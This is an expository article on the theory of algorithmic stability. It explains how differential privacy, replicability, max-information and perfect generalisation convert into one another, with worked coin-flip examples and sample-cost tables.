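# Converting between differential privacy, replicability, max-information and perfect generalisation: methods, sample costs and separations

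## What do the four stability notions require of an algorithm?

An algorithm in statistics or machine learning takes a sample of records from a population and returns an output, such as an estimate, a classifier or a decision about a hypothesis. The output should depend on the population, but it usually also depends on the particular sample. As a result, a reader of the output may learn something about one person in the data, or a finding may disappear when somebody collects new data. Computer scientists call an algorithm stable when its output depends only weakly on the sample it receives.

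Stability has many definitions because people wanted it for different reasons. Differential privacy protects the individuals whose records are in the data. Max-information and perfect generalisation guard against overfitting when an analyst repeatedly reuses a dataset. Replicability lets a second team repeat an analysis on new data and get the identical result. Although the four definitions look quite different, *Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that one can convert an algorithm with any of these properties into one with any other. The new algorithm solves the same problem and needs at most roughly the square of the original number of samples, though some of the conversions work only when the set of possible outputs is finite.

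### Statistical tasks

An algorithm that ignores its data and always answers 0.5 is as stable as can be, and useless. So stability only becomes interesting together with a job to do. Bun and colleagues define a statistical task as a set of pairs (D, G_D), where D is a probability distribution over records and G_D is the set of acceptable outputs when the data come from D. The algorithm A does not know which D it faces. It receives a sample S of n independent records from D and solves the task with failure probability β if, for every pair in the set,

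Pr[A(S) ∈ G_D] ≥ 1 − β.

The probability is over both the random sample and the algorithm's own random choices, called its "coins". The outcome space Y is the set of possible outputs, and the sample complexity is the sample size n the algorithm needs.

In mean estimation, which is about the simplest case, D is a coin flip that lands heads with unknown probability p, and G_D contains every number within tolerance τ of p.

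PAC learning ("probably approximately correct") is the standard model of learning to classify from labelled examples. It fixes a class H of classification rules. In the realizable version, some rule f in H produces all the labels, so each record is a pair (x, f(x)), and an output h is acceptable if Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ α. In the agnostic version, the labels may be noisy or follow no rule in H, and h is acceptable if its error is at most α above the smallest error of any rule in H.

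In both examples, many outputs are acceptable for the same D. A stable algorithm relies on this, because it can give up a little accuracy to make its answer less sensitive to the sample.

### When are two distributions close?

A randomised algorithm, run on a fixed dataset, has a distribution of outputs. Most stability definitions compare two such distributions, and they do it in one of two ways. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

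d_TV(P, Q) = sup over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)|.

The other measure has two parameters. P and Q are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if for every event O

e^(−ε) · (P(O) − δ) ≤ Q(O) ≤ e^ε · P(O) + δ.

With ε = 0, (ε, δ)-indistinguishability means that the total variation distance is at most δ. With δ = 0, it bounds the ratio of an event's probabilities under the two distributions by e^ε, which matters for rare events. A total variation distance of 0.001 allows an event's probability to rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand, whereas (1, 0)-indistinguishability allows it to rise only by a factor of e, about 2.7.

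### Differential privacy

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, trace the definition of differential privacy to two papers of 2006, the first of them by Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single record and every set O of outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

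If each record belongs to one person, nobody who sees the output can tell with much confidence whether that person's record had one value or another. Privacy is pure when δ = 0 and approximate otherwise. Approximate privacy needs a very small δ, because an algorithm that publishes each record independently with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.001, that algorithm would expose about ten people.

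### Max-information

The same 2015 paper introduced max-information, for a different purpose. Textbook guarantees against overfitting assume that the analyst fixes the analysis before looking at the data. In practice people pick variables on a dataset and then fit a regression on the same dataset, or test model after model on one holdout set. Dwork and colleagues had two separate arguments that certain procedures stay safe under such reuse: one for differentially private procedures, one for procedures whose output takes few bits to describe. Max-information covers both. In the version that the conversions use, an algorithm has (ε, δ)-max-information if, for two independent samples S and S′ from the same distribution and every event O about an output and a sample,

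Pr[(A(S), S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(A(S), S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Max-information compares the output paired with the sample that produced it to the same output paired with a fresh sample. Suppose that for any fixed classifier, only one sample in a million would make it look much better than it is. This guarantee doesn't cover an analyst who chooses the classifier after seeing the sample, since she may have chosen one that looks much better on that sample than it is. If max-information is bounded, her chance of being misled in this way is at most e^ε in a million, plus δ.

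In the original definition, the factor is 2^k, with k in bits, and the dataset can come from any distribution, including one with dependent records. Bun and colleagues need the definition only for product distributions, where the records are independent.

*Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) also uses the bound to correct p-values when the analyst picked the test after seeing the data. If the selection has max-information k with additive error β, the significance cut-off α shrinks to (α − β)/2^k. With k = 1 bit and β = 0.01, the usual cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.02.

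### Perfect generalisation

Ordinary generalisation means that a classifier does about as well on the population as on its training data. *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2016) points out that this property can be lost when the output is processed further. A learner can return an accurate classifier that also encodes the whole training set, and anyone who decodes that set can build a second classifier that overfits as badly as they like. The paper's strongest remedy is perfect generalisation. An algorithm A is (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalising if for every distribution D there is a distribution Sim_D over outputs such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample S, the distribution of A(S) is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from Sim_D.

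Sim_D is a simulator that has access to the population but not to the sample. If it produces nearly the same outputs as the algorithm, the algorithm's output contains almost no information about the sample beyond what the population implies. Cummings and colleagues note that this also protects a whole sample at once, such as the combined records of a school or hospital.

In *Typical Stability*, Bassily and Freund (2016) separately developed nearly the same definition as perfect generalisation. Theirs does not assume that the records are independent, so it can apply to data such as the nodes of a graph. Perfect generalisation is the special case with independent records.

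The proofs use two forms of perfect generalisation, one with a simulator and one with two samples. The two-sample form requires that, with probability at least 1 − β over independent samples S₁ and S₂, the distributions of A(S₁) and A(S₂) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Each form implies the other with a small loss in the parameters. Cummings and colleagues show that the simulator form with parameters (β, ε, δ) implies the two-sample form with (2β, 2ε, 3δ), provided ε is below ln 2. Bun and colleagues prove the converse with parameters (√β, ε, δ + √β), using the algorithm's output on a fresh random sample as the simulator.

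One-way perfect generalisation keeps only the upper bound,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Sim_D ∈ O] + δ.

The one-way definition prevents any output from being much likelier on the actual sample than under the simulator, but allows the reverse. Applying the bound to the complement of a set of outputs O still gives a lower bound on the probability of O. From this, Bun and colleagues deduce that a one-way algorithm also meets the two-way definition with parameters (β, 0, 2ε + δ). This two-way guarantee doesn't bound the ratio of the two probabilities for rare events.

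### Replicability

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, start from the trouble that empirical science has in repeating its own findings. They cite the biotechnology company Amgen, which managed to replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in haematology and oncology. Their proposal is to make repeatability a property of the algorithm. Write A(S; r) for the output on sample S with coins r. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution D,

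Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from D and both runs use the same r. A research team that publishes its code and its random seed thus allows another team to collect new data and, most of the time, get exactly the same answer.

Shared coins are essential. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) mentions learning tasks that no algorithm can solve with this degree of replicability when each run has its own coins. Without shared coins, one has to settle for an older notion, global stability. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) remarks that under global stability the same output may come up only 1% of the time.

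Impagliazzo and colleagues also give a two-parameter form of replicability, which is often easier to work with. For a distribution D, coins r are η-good if there is a canonical output z_r, which may depend on r, such that Pr[A(S; r) = z_r] ≥ 1 − η over the draw of the sample S from D. The algorithm is (η, ν)-replicable if, for every D, random coins are η-good with probability at least 1 − ν. An (η, ν)-replicable algorithm is (2η + ν)-replicable, because two runs with the same coins can differ only if the coins are not η-good or at least one run does not return the canonical output. Conversely, if the coins are not η-good, two runs differ with probability at least η, so a ρ-replicable algorithm is (ρ/ν, ν)-replicable for any ν between ρ and 1. For example, a 0.01-replicable algorithm is (0.1, 0.1)-replicable.

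Impagliazzo and colleagues first called replicability "reproducibility", but renamed it because the Association for Computing Machinery reserves that word for repeating an analysis on the same data. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2021), in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, had independently defined pseudo-global stability, which is the two-parameter form plus a requirement that the canonical output be accurate. They used it to study user-level privacy, where each person contributes many records and the algorithm must protect all of them together.

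### Where the definitions differ

| Notion | What changes in the data | Which datasets count | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | one record | every dataset, however unlikely | output distributions, roughly |
| Max-information | the whole sample | samples from a common distribution, up to a small error | joint distribution of output and sample, one-sided and roughly |
| Perfect generalisation | the whole sample | all but a fraction β of samples | output distributions, roughly |
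| Replicability | the whole sample | most pairs of samples | the outputs themselves |

Each of these columns matters. Cummings and colleagues show why the one on datasets does, using a simple algorithm that takes n bits, with n even. It returns "Strange" if the first half of the sample is all ones and the second half all zeros, and "Normal" otherwise. Whatever the bias of the coin generating the bits, the strange sample has probability at most 2^(−n), so a simulator that always answers "Normal" matches the algorithm on almost every sample. The algorithm is therefore perfectly generalising with ε = δ = 0, and it is replicable by the same reasoning. But it is not differentially private for any finite ε and any δ below 1, because privacy must also hold on the strange dataset, where changing one bit changes the answer with certainty.

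One can check replicability on a given population by running the algorithm twice on fresh samples with the same seed and comparing the outputs. Checking differential privacy requires comparing whole output distributions over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, and Impagliazzo and colleagues cite results that this is infeasible for an auditor who can only query the algorithm.

### Ten thousand flips of a coin

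The sample mean of n = 10,000 fair coin flips has a standard deviation of 0.005, so it estimates the coin's bias to within 0.01 about 95% of the time. Despite this accuracy, it is far from replicable, because two independent samples have exactly the same mean only about once in 177 tries.

Impagliazzo and colleagues make such estimates replicable by rounding. Their algorithm cuts the number line into intervals of width 0.1 and returns the midpoint of the interval that contains the sample mean. If the grid is fixed and a boundary lies at 0.5, two runs on a fair coin disagree about half the time. Moving the boundary causes the same problem for a coin with a different bias. So the algorithm shifts the grid by a random offset between 0 and 0.1, and both runs use the same offset. They then disagree only if a boundary falls between their two sample means. The means are on average 0.0056 apart and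 the boundaries are 0.1 apart, so the probability of disagreement is 0.0056/0.1, or about 6%. Rounding makes the estimate less accurate, since the midpoint can be up to 0.05 away from the sample mean.

For about 80% of offsets, no boundary lies within 0.01 of 0.5, and at least 97% of samples then give the same midpoint, which is the canonical output. When a boundary lies exactly at 0.5, two midpoints are equally common, so neither is canonical.

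Changing one flip moves the mean by 1/10,000 = 0.0001, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 0.0001 makes the mean (1, 0)-differentially private. This noise is much smaller than the sampling error. However, the outputs are not identical across runs. Even if both runs use the same internal randomness and add the same noise, they add it to different means.

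The noisy mean also fails perfect generalisation. Two typical samples have means about 56 noise scales apart, so their output distributions hardly overlap and the output reveals the sample mean almost exactly. Bassily and Freund's remedy is to scale the noise to how much the statistic varies between samples, whereas differential privacy scales it to the effect of one record. With Laplace noise of scale 0.1 and a simulator that adds the same noise to the true bias, the ratio of probabilities stays below e^0.1 on 95% of samples, so the noisy mean is (0.05, 0.1, 0)-perfectly generalising. Differential privacy with the same ε = 0.1 would need a scale of only 0.001. The factor of 100 between the two scales is √n, and Cummings and colleagues prove that a loss of order √n in ε is unavoidable in general when a purely private algorithm is treated as a perfectly generalising one.

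With a random offset, the rounded mean is uniformly distributed over an interval of width 0.1 around the sample mean. Changing one flip shifts that interval by 0.0001, so the total variation distance between the two output distributions is 0.001 and the algorithm is (0, 0.001)-differentially private. This is the same weak δ discussed earlier, which would also permit publishing ten records outright.

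### The price of a smaller ρ

In the coin example, the spread of the sample mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the disagreement on the same grid therefore takes four times as many flips, and reducing it from 5.6% to 0.56% takes a million flips.

The same square law holds for any task. Impagliazzo and colleagues show how to take an (η, ν)-replicable algorithm with m samples, η below 1/2 and failure probability β, and build a ρ-replicable one for any smaller ρ. The new algorithm draws about log(1/β) strings of coins. For each string it runs the old algorithm on many fresh samples and estimates how often each output appears. It then picks a random threshold between 1/2 and 1 − η and looks for an output whose frequency exceeds it. Such an output must be the canonical one for that string, because no two outputs can both appear more than half the time. The algorithm returns the first one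 it finds. Two runs that share the strings and the thresholds disagree only if some frequency lies so close to its threshold that sampling error puts it on different sides in the two runs. Making that unlikely takes, up to logarithmic factors,

m · log³(1/β) / (ρ² · (1/2 − η)²)

samples. So improving replicability from a constant to ρ multiplies the sample size by about 1/ρ², or 10,000 for ρ = 0.01. The failure probability also rises somewhat, to the order of β + ρ.

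One cannot do much better in general. Impagliazzo and colleagues consider deciding whether a coin's bias is at least 1/2 + τ or at most 1/2 − τ. Without a stability requirement, this takes on the order of 1/τ² flips for a constant failure probability. A ρ-replicable algorithm needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) flips.

### Implications and reductions

One notion can lead to another by implication or by reduction. An implication means that any algorithm with the first property also has the second, perhaps with worse parameters. A reduction builds a new algorithm that has the second property and still solves the task, and it may use the old algorithm as a subroutine.

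The "Strange"/"Normal" algorithm is perfectly generalising but not private, so perfect generalisation does not imply privacy. However, Cummings and colleagues convert perfectly generalising algorithms into private ones by running them on n records drawn with replacement from the given dataset. In this example, even if the given dataset is the strange one, the redrawn sample is strange with probability only 2^(−n), so the new algorithm is effectively private. In general, for small enough β and ε, their construction turns (β, ε, δ)-perfect generalisation into (4ε, 16δ + 2β)-differential privacy. Its effect on accuracy is harder to control. They prove that it preserves accuracy for agnostic PAC learning, but there is no general analysis for other tasks.

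The first five rows below follow the diagram in the conference version of Bun and colleagues' paper, and the last two come from Cummings and colleagues. The sample counts omit constant factors, and those in the first five rows assume that ε is below a small constant and δ is a small inverse power of n.

| From | To | Kind | Samples, if the original needs n | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicability with constant ρ | (ε, δ)-differential privacy | reduction | n · log(1/δ)/ε | none |
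| (ε, δ)-differential privacy | max-information | reduction | n² | independent records |
| Max-information | one-way perfect generalisation | implication | n | none |
| One-way perfect generalisation | replicability | reduction, by correlated sampling (shared coins that make close distributions usually yield the same draw) | n | finite outcome space; can be slow to compute |
| Replicability with constant ρ | perfect generalisation | reduction | n/ε², times powers of log(1/ε) and log(1/δ) | none |
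| Perfect generalisation | differential privacy | reduction | n | accuracy proved for agnostic PAC learning |
| Pure differential privacy | perfect generalisation | implication | n, but ε grows by a factor of about √n | finite outcome space |

Converting approximate differential privacy to replicability takes the steps in the second, third and fourth rows, in that order. Together they require about n² samples, and the entire increase comes from the step from privacy to max-information.

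## How does a replicable algorithm yield a private one?

A natural first step towards differential privacy is to divide the data into separate blocks, run an algorithm on each block, and return the output that most runs produce. Each record lies in only one block, so changing it can alter only one of the results. But an ordinary algorithm rarely returns exactly the same output on two blocks, so there is usually no majority output. If the algorithm is replicable and uses the same random coins on every block, most runs return the canonical output for those coins.

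The coin example now has a million flips of a fair coin, split into 100 blocks of 10,000. Each block's mean is rounded to a grid midpoint, and all the blocks share one random offset. For about 80% of offsets, at least 97 of the 100 blocks, on average, return the same midpoint. Changing one flip can move at most one block's mean across a boundary, so a leading count of 97 drops to 96 at worst. If a boundary lies exactly at 0.5, the blocks split about evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, and either is an acceptable estimate.

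This is wasteful for a single coin, since adding a little noise to the mean of 10,000 flips gives privacy with a hundredth of the data. But voting across blocks works for any kind of output, including classifiers and yes/no decisions, which can't have noise added in the same way.

### Picking the winner privately

The choice of output needs some randomness, because always returning the most frequent one would not be private. If two outputs are nearly tied, changing one record can change which is returned.

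Bun and colleagues use a selection rule that is (ε, δ)-differentially private when one vote changes. It always returns an output whose count is within c · log(1/δ)/ε of the highest count, where c is a constant. They credit it to several earlier papers, the oldest being a 2009 paper by Korolova and colleagues on publishing search queries. A simple version works like this:

1. Count the votes for every output that received at least one.
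2. Add independent Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count.
3. Discard every output whose noisy count is below 1 + 2 · ln(1/δ)/ε.
4. Return the output with the highest remaining noisy count, or a fixed default if none remains.

When one vote changes, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1. With the noise added, each of these changes alters the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they alter it by a factor of at most e^ε.

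The threshold is needed for outputs that appear in only one of the two datasets. If one person's record leads its block to return an output that no other block returns, releasing that output would reveal that the record was in the dataset. With the threshold above, the noise lifts a single vote over the threshold with probability at most δ/2. For ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−6), the threshold is about 29 votes, and an output with 97 votes falls below it with probability under 10^(−15). Because Laplace noise is unbounded, this simple version can very occasionally miss the margin of c · log(1/δ)/ε, while versions with bounded noise never miss it. The rule ignores outputs without votes, so the bound does not depend on the number of possible outputs.

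This privacy argument doesn't use replicability. For any fixed coins, changing one record changes at most one vote, even on unlikely datasets, and averaging over the coins preserves the guarantee. For example, if one block given to the "Strange"/"Normal" algorithm happens to be the strange sample, it contributes only one vote for "Strange". Flipping one bit in that block removes the vote, and the selection rule hides the change.

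Replicability matters only for accuracy. Without it, the votes scatter across many outputs, and the selection rule may return one that received few votes. Privacy holds for every fixed choice of the replicable algorithm's random coins, so one could publish these coins, but the noise in the selection rule has to stay secret.

### The full procedure

With a single string of coins, the procedure can fail too often. A 0.01-replicable algorithm is (0.1, 0.1)-replicable, so up to one string in ten may have no output that 90% of samples return. Bun and colleagues therefore use several strings. Let n be the sample size of the replicable algorithm and β its failure probability. The procedure is:

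1. Draw on the order of log(1/β) independent strings of coins.
2. For each string, set aside on the order of log(1/δ)/ε + log(1/β) blocks of n fresh records. No two blocks share a record, even across strings.
3. Run the replicable algorithm on each block, with the coins for that block.
4. Pool all the outputs and apply the private selection rule once.

Multiplying the number of strings by the number of blocks per string gives a total of

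n · O(log(1/δ) · log(1/β)/ε + log²(1/β))

records. The new algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private and fails with probability O(β log(1/β)). If β is a constant, this is the n · log(1/δ)/ε from the table of conversions above. The original algorithm only has to be 0.01-replicable, so there is no need to pay the 1/ρ² price of a smaller ρ first.

### Why the winner is usually correct

The proof has to show that a correct output gets many votes and that no wrong output does.

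Each string is good with probability at least 0.9. Three strings are enough when β = 0.01, since all three are bad with probability at most 0.001. Given a good string, each of its blocks independently returns the canonical output with probability at least 0.9. Let L = log(1/δ)/ε + log(1/β). A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random variables falls far from its mean, shows that with enough blocks the canonical output gets at least 2cL votes, except with probability β/4. The selection rule returns an output at most c · log(1/δ)/ε votes behind the leader, so that output has at least cL votes.

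It remains to rule out a wrong output with that many votes. On average, at most a fraction β of all votes are wrong. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t, so the fraction of wrong votes exceeds a small constant times 1/log(1/β) with probability at most about β log(1/β). Otherwise, there are fewer than cL wrong votes in total, so no single wrong output can receive cL votes.

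The analysis uses Markov's inequality, which is crude, because the votes are not independent enough for a Chernoff bound. Suppose a few of the algorithm's random strings, with total probability β, have a wrong canonical output. If the procedure draws one of them, nearly all the blocks that use it return the same wrong output. This output can tie with the correct ones, because different strings may have different canonical outputs, which splits the correct votes. The chance of drawing such a string among roughly log(1/β) strings is roughly β log(1/β). The extra logarithm in the failure probability therefore comes from drawing more than one string and pooling the votes.

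### Letting a string return nothing

Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) remove that logarithm in *Differential privacy from axioms*, and their version fails with probability at most 5β. They need this version to prove that every privacy measure satisfying four axioms is equivalent to differential privacy, up to polynomial factors in the sample size.

The algorithm holds a separate vote for each string instead of pooling the votes. For each string, a subroutine called Pick-Heavy applies private selection to the votes and computes a noisy version of the highest count. If the noisy count is above 70% of the number of blocks, Pick-Heavy returns the selected output. Otherwise it returns nothing. The algorithm then picks uniformly at random among the returned outputs. If there are none, it returns a random element of the outcome space.

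Ordinary selection always returns an output, which may be wrong when a string has no canonical output and the votes are scattered. Pick-Heavy avoids most of these errors because it can return nothing. Suppose a string has no canonical output, but the algorithm using it is right on at least half of all samples. A wrong output will then very rarely reach 60% of the votes, so Pick-Heavy almost always returns either a right output or nothing. The remaining danger comes from strings with which the algorithm is wrong on more than half of all samples. These strings have total probability at most 2β, because the algorithm's overall failure probability is β.

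Blanc and colleagues calculate that each string produces a wrong output with probability at most 2.2β and a right one with probability at least 0.49. A random choice among the outputs is then wrong with probability at most 4.9β, and the case where every string returns nothing adds at most β/10. An unlucky string raises the error much less than it would in a pooled vote, because the final choice usually falls on a different string.

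Changing one record affects the vote for only one string, so holding separate votes doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and each vote can use the full ε and δ. Each call to Pick-Heavy must divide ε and δ between selecting the output and measuring its count.

The sample size becomes

n · O(log(1/β) · (log(1/β) + log(1/δ))/ε).

The only change from the earlier bound is that log²(1/β) is now divided by ε. The noise on the highest count has scale of order 1/ε, so each vote needs at least log(1/β)/ε blocks to keep the noise from pushing a count across the 70% line.

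### What a smaller δ costs

Both bounds depend on δ only through its logarithm. The table sets every hidden constant to 1 and uses natural logarithms, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01. Each entry is the number of blocks, and each block holds n records.

| δ | Pooled vote (Bun and colleagues) | Separate votes (Blanc and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 339 | 530 |
| 10^(−6) | 657 | 848 |
| 10^(−9) | 976 | 1,166 |

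So making δ a million times smaller multiplies the number of samples needed by 2.9 in the pooled vote and by 2.2 with separate votes. The real constants would change the absolute numbers, perhaps by a lot. Lowering ε increases the number of samples much more. At δ = 10^(−9), going from ε = 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the pooled figure by 9.8. At ε = 1 the two formulas coincide.

### Where the idea comes from

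The voting argument is older than the definition of replicability. Bun, Livni and Moran used it in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) to prove that a class of classification rules can be PAC learned with approximate differential privacy if its Littlestone dimension d is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes that the best possible learner may have to make when it labels examples one at a time and sees the correct label after each guess. Alon and colleagues had shown in 2019 that d must be finite for such learning to be possible, so the two results together settle which classes can be learned privately in this sense.

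They use global stability, which requires one particular classifier to appear with probability at least η over the sample and the algorithm's internal randomness. They construct a globally stable learner for every class with finite d, but the η their proof guarantees is tiny, only about one in 34 billion for d = 3. The procedure needs more than 1/η blocks for a classifier that rare to appear more than once.

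A small η also means that frequency alone can't identify a good classifier, because as many as 2/η classifiers may be frequent enough to be candidates, and some may be inaccurate. So the procedure first privately publishes a short list of frequent classifiers. It then uses fresh records to select one, choosing each classifier with probability proportional to exp(−ε · errors/2), where "errors" is the number of fresh records it mislabels. This step works because in PAC learning anyone with labelled data can estimate how good a classifier is. For a general statistical task there may be no way to check whether an output is acceptable, because the set G_D depends on the unknown distribution. A replicable algorithm doesn't need this check, because a correct output gets enough votes to be selected by frequency alone.

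Two later papers extend the histogram step to other kinds of learning. *On the Equivalence between Online and Private Learnability beyond Binary Classification* (2020) applies it to problems with more than two labels. *Littlestone Classes are Privately Online Learnable* (2021) adapts the strategy to data that arrive as a sequence, with copies of the algorithm running on disjoint subsequences.

Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi introduced shared coins in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, where each person casts one vote based on all of their own records. Shared coins raise the frequency of the winning classifier from a tiny η to nearly 1, but each person needs a number of records polynomial in d. The number of votes then drops to O(log(1/(δβ))/ε), however complicated the class is. They use a single string of coins, so they need a learner whose string is good with probability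 at least 1 − β/3. Bun and colleagues use several strings, so they can start with a learner whose string is good with probability 0.9, and their argument covers every statistical task.

### Resampling instead of voting

Perfectly generalising algorithms can be made private more directly, without using blocks. The conversion by Cummings and colleagues mentioned earlier runs the algorithm once on n records drawn with replacement from the dataset.

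To see why this is private, take two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record. A resample misses that record with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, and any resample that misses it is equally likely under S and S′. Perfect generalisation must hold for every distribution, including the one that picks a random record from S, so that distribution has a simulator, as does the corresponding one for S′. If β is below about 18%, at least one resample T* misses the record and is typical for both distributions. The output on T* is then close to both simulators, so the simulators are close to each other. A typical resample of S can therefore be linked to a typical resample of S′ in four steps, through the first simulator, T* and the second simulator, which gives the 4ε in the guarantee of (4ε, 16δ + 2β)-differential privacy.

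This conversion needs no extra records, but it gives a small δ only if the original algorithm's β is already small. For δ = 10^(−9), β must be at most 5 × 10^(−10), and achieving that may have taken many records. Voting reaches the same δ from an algorithm that is only 0.01-replicable.

The other difficulty is accuracy, because the algorithm now receives records from the dataset instead of the population, and its guarantee applies to the dataset. In agnostic PAC learning, this increases the error by at most a constant factor. With enough records, every rule in the class has nearly the same error on the dataset as on the population, and any accurate agnostic learner needs about that many records anyway.

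Resampling can make algorithms for other tasks fail badly. For example, one could test whether a distribution over a million items is uniform by counting matching pairs in a sample of 10,000. A uniform distribution would produce about 50 matching pairs. A resample of the same size contains about 5,000 because it repeats records, so the test would reject a uniform distribution almost every time.

Because the reduction keeps the sample size the same, Cummings and colleagues could also use it to prove impossibility results. Threshold functions label a number 1 if it is at most some cut-off and 0 otherwise. When δ is small enough, no differentially private learner that must return a threshold function can learn this class over an infinite domain. By the reduction, no perfectly generalising agnostic learner can either. For tasks outside PAC learning, Bun and colleagues avoid the accuracy problem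 by first making the perfectly generalising algorithm replicable, which requires a finite outcome space, and then taking the vote.

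## How does privacy limit what an output reveals about the whole sample?

Voting turns a replicable algorithm into a private one with few additional samples. Turning a private algorithm into a replicable one is harder, because a guarantee about changing one record has to be extended to a whole new sample. This conversion uses max-information as an intermediate step.

Write k for the max-information and β for its additive error, to leave ε and δ for differential privacy. The definition then reads, for a fresh sample S′ and every event O,

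Pr[(A(S), S) ∈ O] ≤ e^k · Pr[(A(S), S′) ∈ O] + β.

The unit of k is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

### Changing the records one at a time

Under pure differential privacy, changing one record in a dataset multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε. Changing all n records therefore multiplies it by at most e^(nε), so this bound holds between any two datasets of n records. Dwork and colleagues use this argument, known as group privacy, to show that k is at most nε, with β = 0, whatever distribution the dataset comes from.

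With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, nε is 100 nats, so the bound lets an event become e^100, or about 10^43, times likelier, which gives no protection against overfitting. The bound for approximate privacy is even weaker because, over n changes, δ grows to δ · (e^(nε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is far above 1 here even for δ = 10^(−9).

The group privacy bound is pessimistic because it allows for the case where all n changes shift the probability in the same direction. If the records are independent, most of their effects cancel.

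### Why independent records help

Fix one output y and compare how likely it is on a sample S with how likely it is on a fresh sample S′:

g(S) = ln( Pr[A(S) = y] / Pr[A(S′) = y] ).

Pure differential privacy ensures that changing one record changes g by at most ε. If the records are independent, McDiarmid's inequality therefore implies that g exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−2t²/(nε²)). So g typically varies by at most about ε√n, compared with the group privacy bound of nε. The mean of g is at most 0, because the average of e^g over fresh samples is 1.

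Max-information concerns the sample that produced y, rather than a fresh one. Given that the output was y, each sample S is e^(g(S)) times as likely as before, so g tends to be larger. If g is normally distributed with variance nε²/4, the value that matches McDiarmid's inequality, then its mean must be −nε²/8 over fresh samples, and the reweighting raises it to +nε²/8. The shift is therefore of order nε², and the spread is of order ε√n.

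Dwork and colleagues proved a bound of this form in 2015. For pure privacy and independent records from one distribution,

k ≤ nε²/2 + ε · √(n · ln(2/β)/2).

Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, reduce the first term to a quarter of its size:

k ≤ nε²/8 + ε · √(n · ln(1/β)/2).

The normal distribution suggests the same bound. The table gives all three bounds in nats for n = 10,000 and β = 0.001.

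| ε | Group privacy | Dwork and colleagues | Lampert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 69.5 | 31.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,195 | 1,436 |

At ε = 0.01, an event's probability can increase by a factor of about 7, plus β = 0.001. For very rare events, the added 0.001 matters more than the factor of 7, but under pure privacy, lowering β to 10^(−9) only raises the bound from 1.98 to 3.34 nats.

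A simple algorithm comes close to the 2026 bound. It takes a sample of 10,000 fair coin flips and publishes them after independently reversing each one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). This is (ε, 0)-differentially private, and for ε = 0.01 each published flip is correct with probability 0.5025. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then a sum of 10,000 independent terms, and this sum has mean 0.125 and standard deviation 0.5. It stays below about 1.67 in 99.9% of runs, compared with the bound of 1.98. For a fixed small ε, the mean grows in proportion to the number of flips n, so no argument that uses only privacy and independence can avoid the term of order nε².

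To keep the 2026 bound from growing with n, ε has to be near 1/√n. If ε = c/√n, the bound becomes c²/8 + c · √(ln(1/β)/2). With β = 0.001, this is 1.98 nats for c = 1 and 0.1 nats for c = 0.054. For larger ε, such as the constant values common in work on privacy, the bound grows with the sample size.

At ε = 1/√n, the Laplace noise that makes the mean of n coin flips private has scale 1/(nε) = 1/√n, which is twice the standard deviation of the sample mean of a fair coin. This noise is large enough to hide which of the typical samples the algorithm received.

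### When the records depend on each other

If the entries of a dataset are not independent, even a purely differentially private algorithm can reveal the whole dataset. Suppose the dataset is equally likely to be any of a million random 10,000-bit strings, and the algorithm has the list of these strings. Any two of them differ in about 5,000 places. The algorithm returns a string from the list with probability proportional to e^(−ε · d/2), where d is the number of places where that string differs from the dataset. This is (ε, 0)-differentially private, because changing one bit of the dataset changes every d by at most 1.

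For ε = 0.01, the true string has weight 1 and each of the others has weight about e^(−25). The others together weigh only about 0.00001, so the algorithm almost always returns the exact dataset. A guess made without the data would be right one time in a million, so the max-information is about ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. This is below the group privacy bound of 100 but well above the bound of 1.98 for independent records.

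*Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* uses a 2012 construction by De to derive a similar limit for approximate privacy. When the records are dependent, some (ε, δ)-private algorithms have max-information far above any bound that holds for independent records.

This matters even when the original records are independent, because analysts often run several algorithms in sequence. Dwork and colleagues show that if each algorithm's max-information is bounded for every data distribution, the k's and the β's each add up over the sequence. Bounds that hold only for independent records cannot be added like this, since the first algorithm's output can make the records dependent. The 2016 paper gives an example using error-correcting codes, which are sets of strings that lie far apart. An algorithm with few possible outputs runs first, an (ε, δ)-private algorithm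 runs second, and together they recover the dataset exactly. But the private algorithm can safely run first, on independent records, followed by any sequence of algorithms with bounded max-information.
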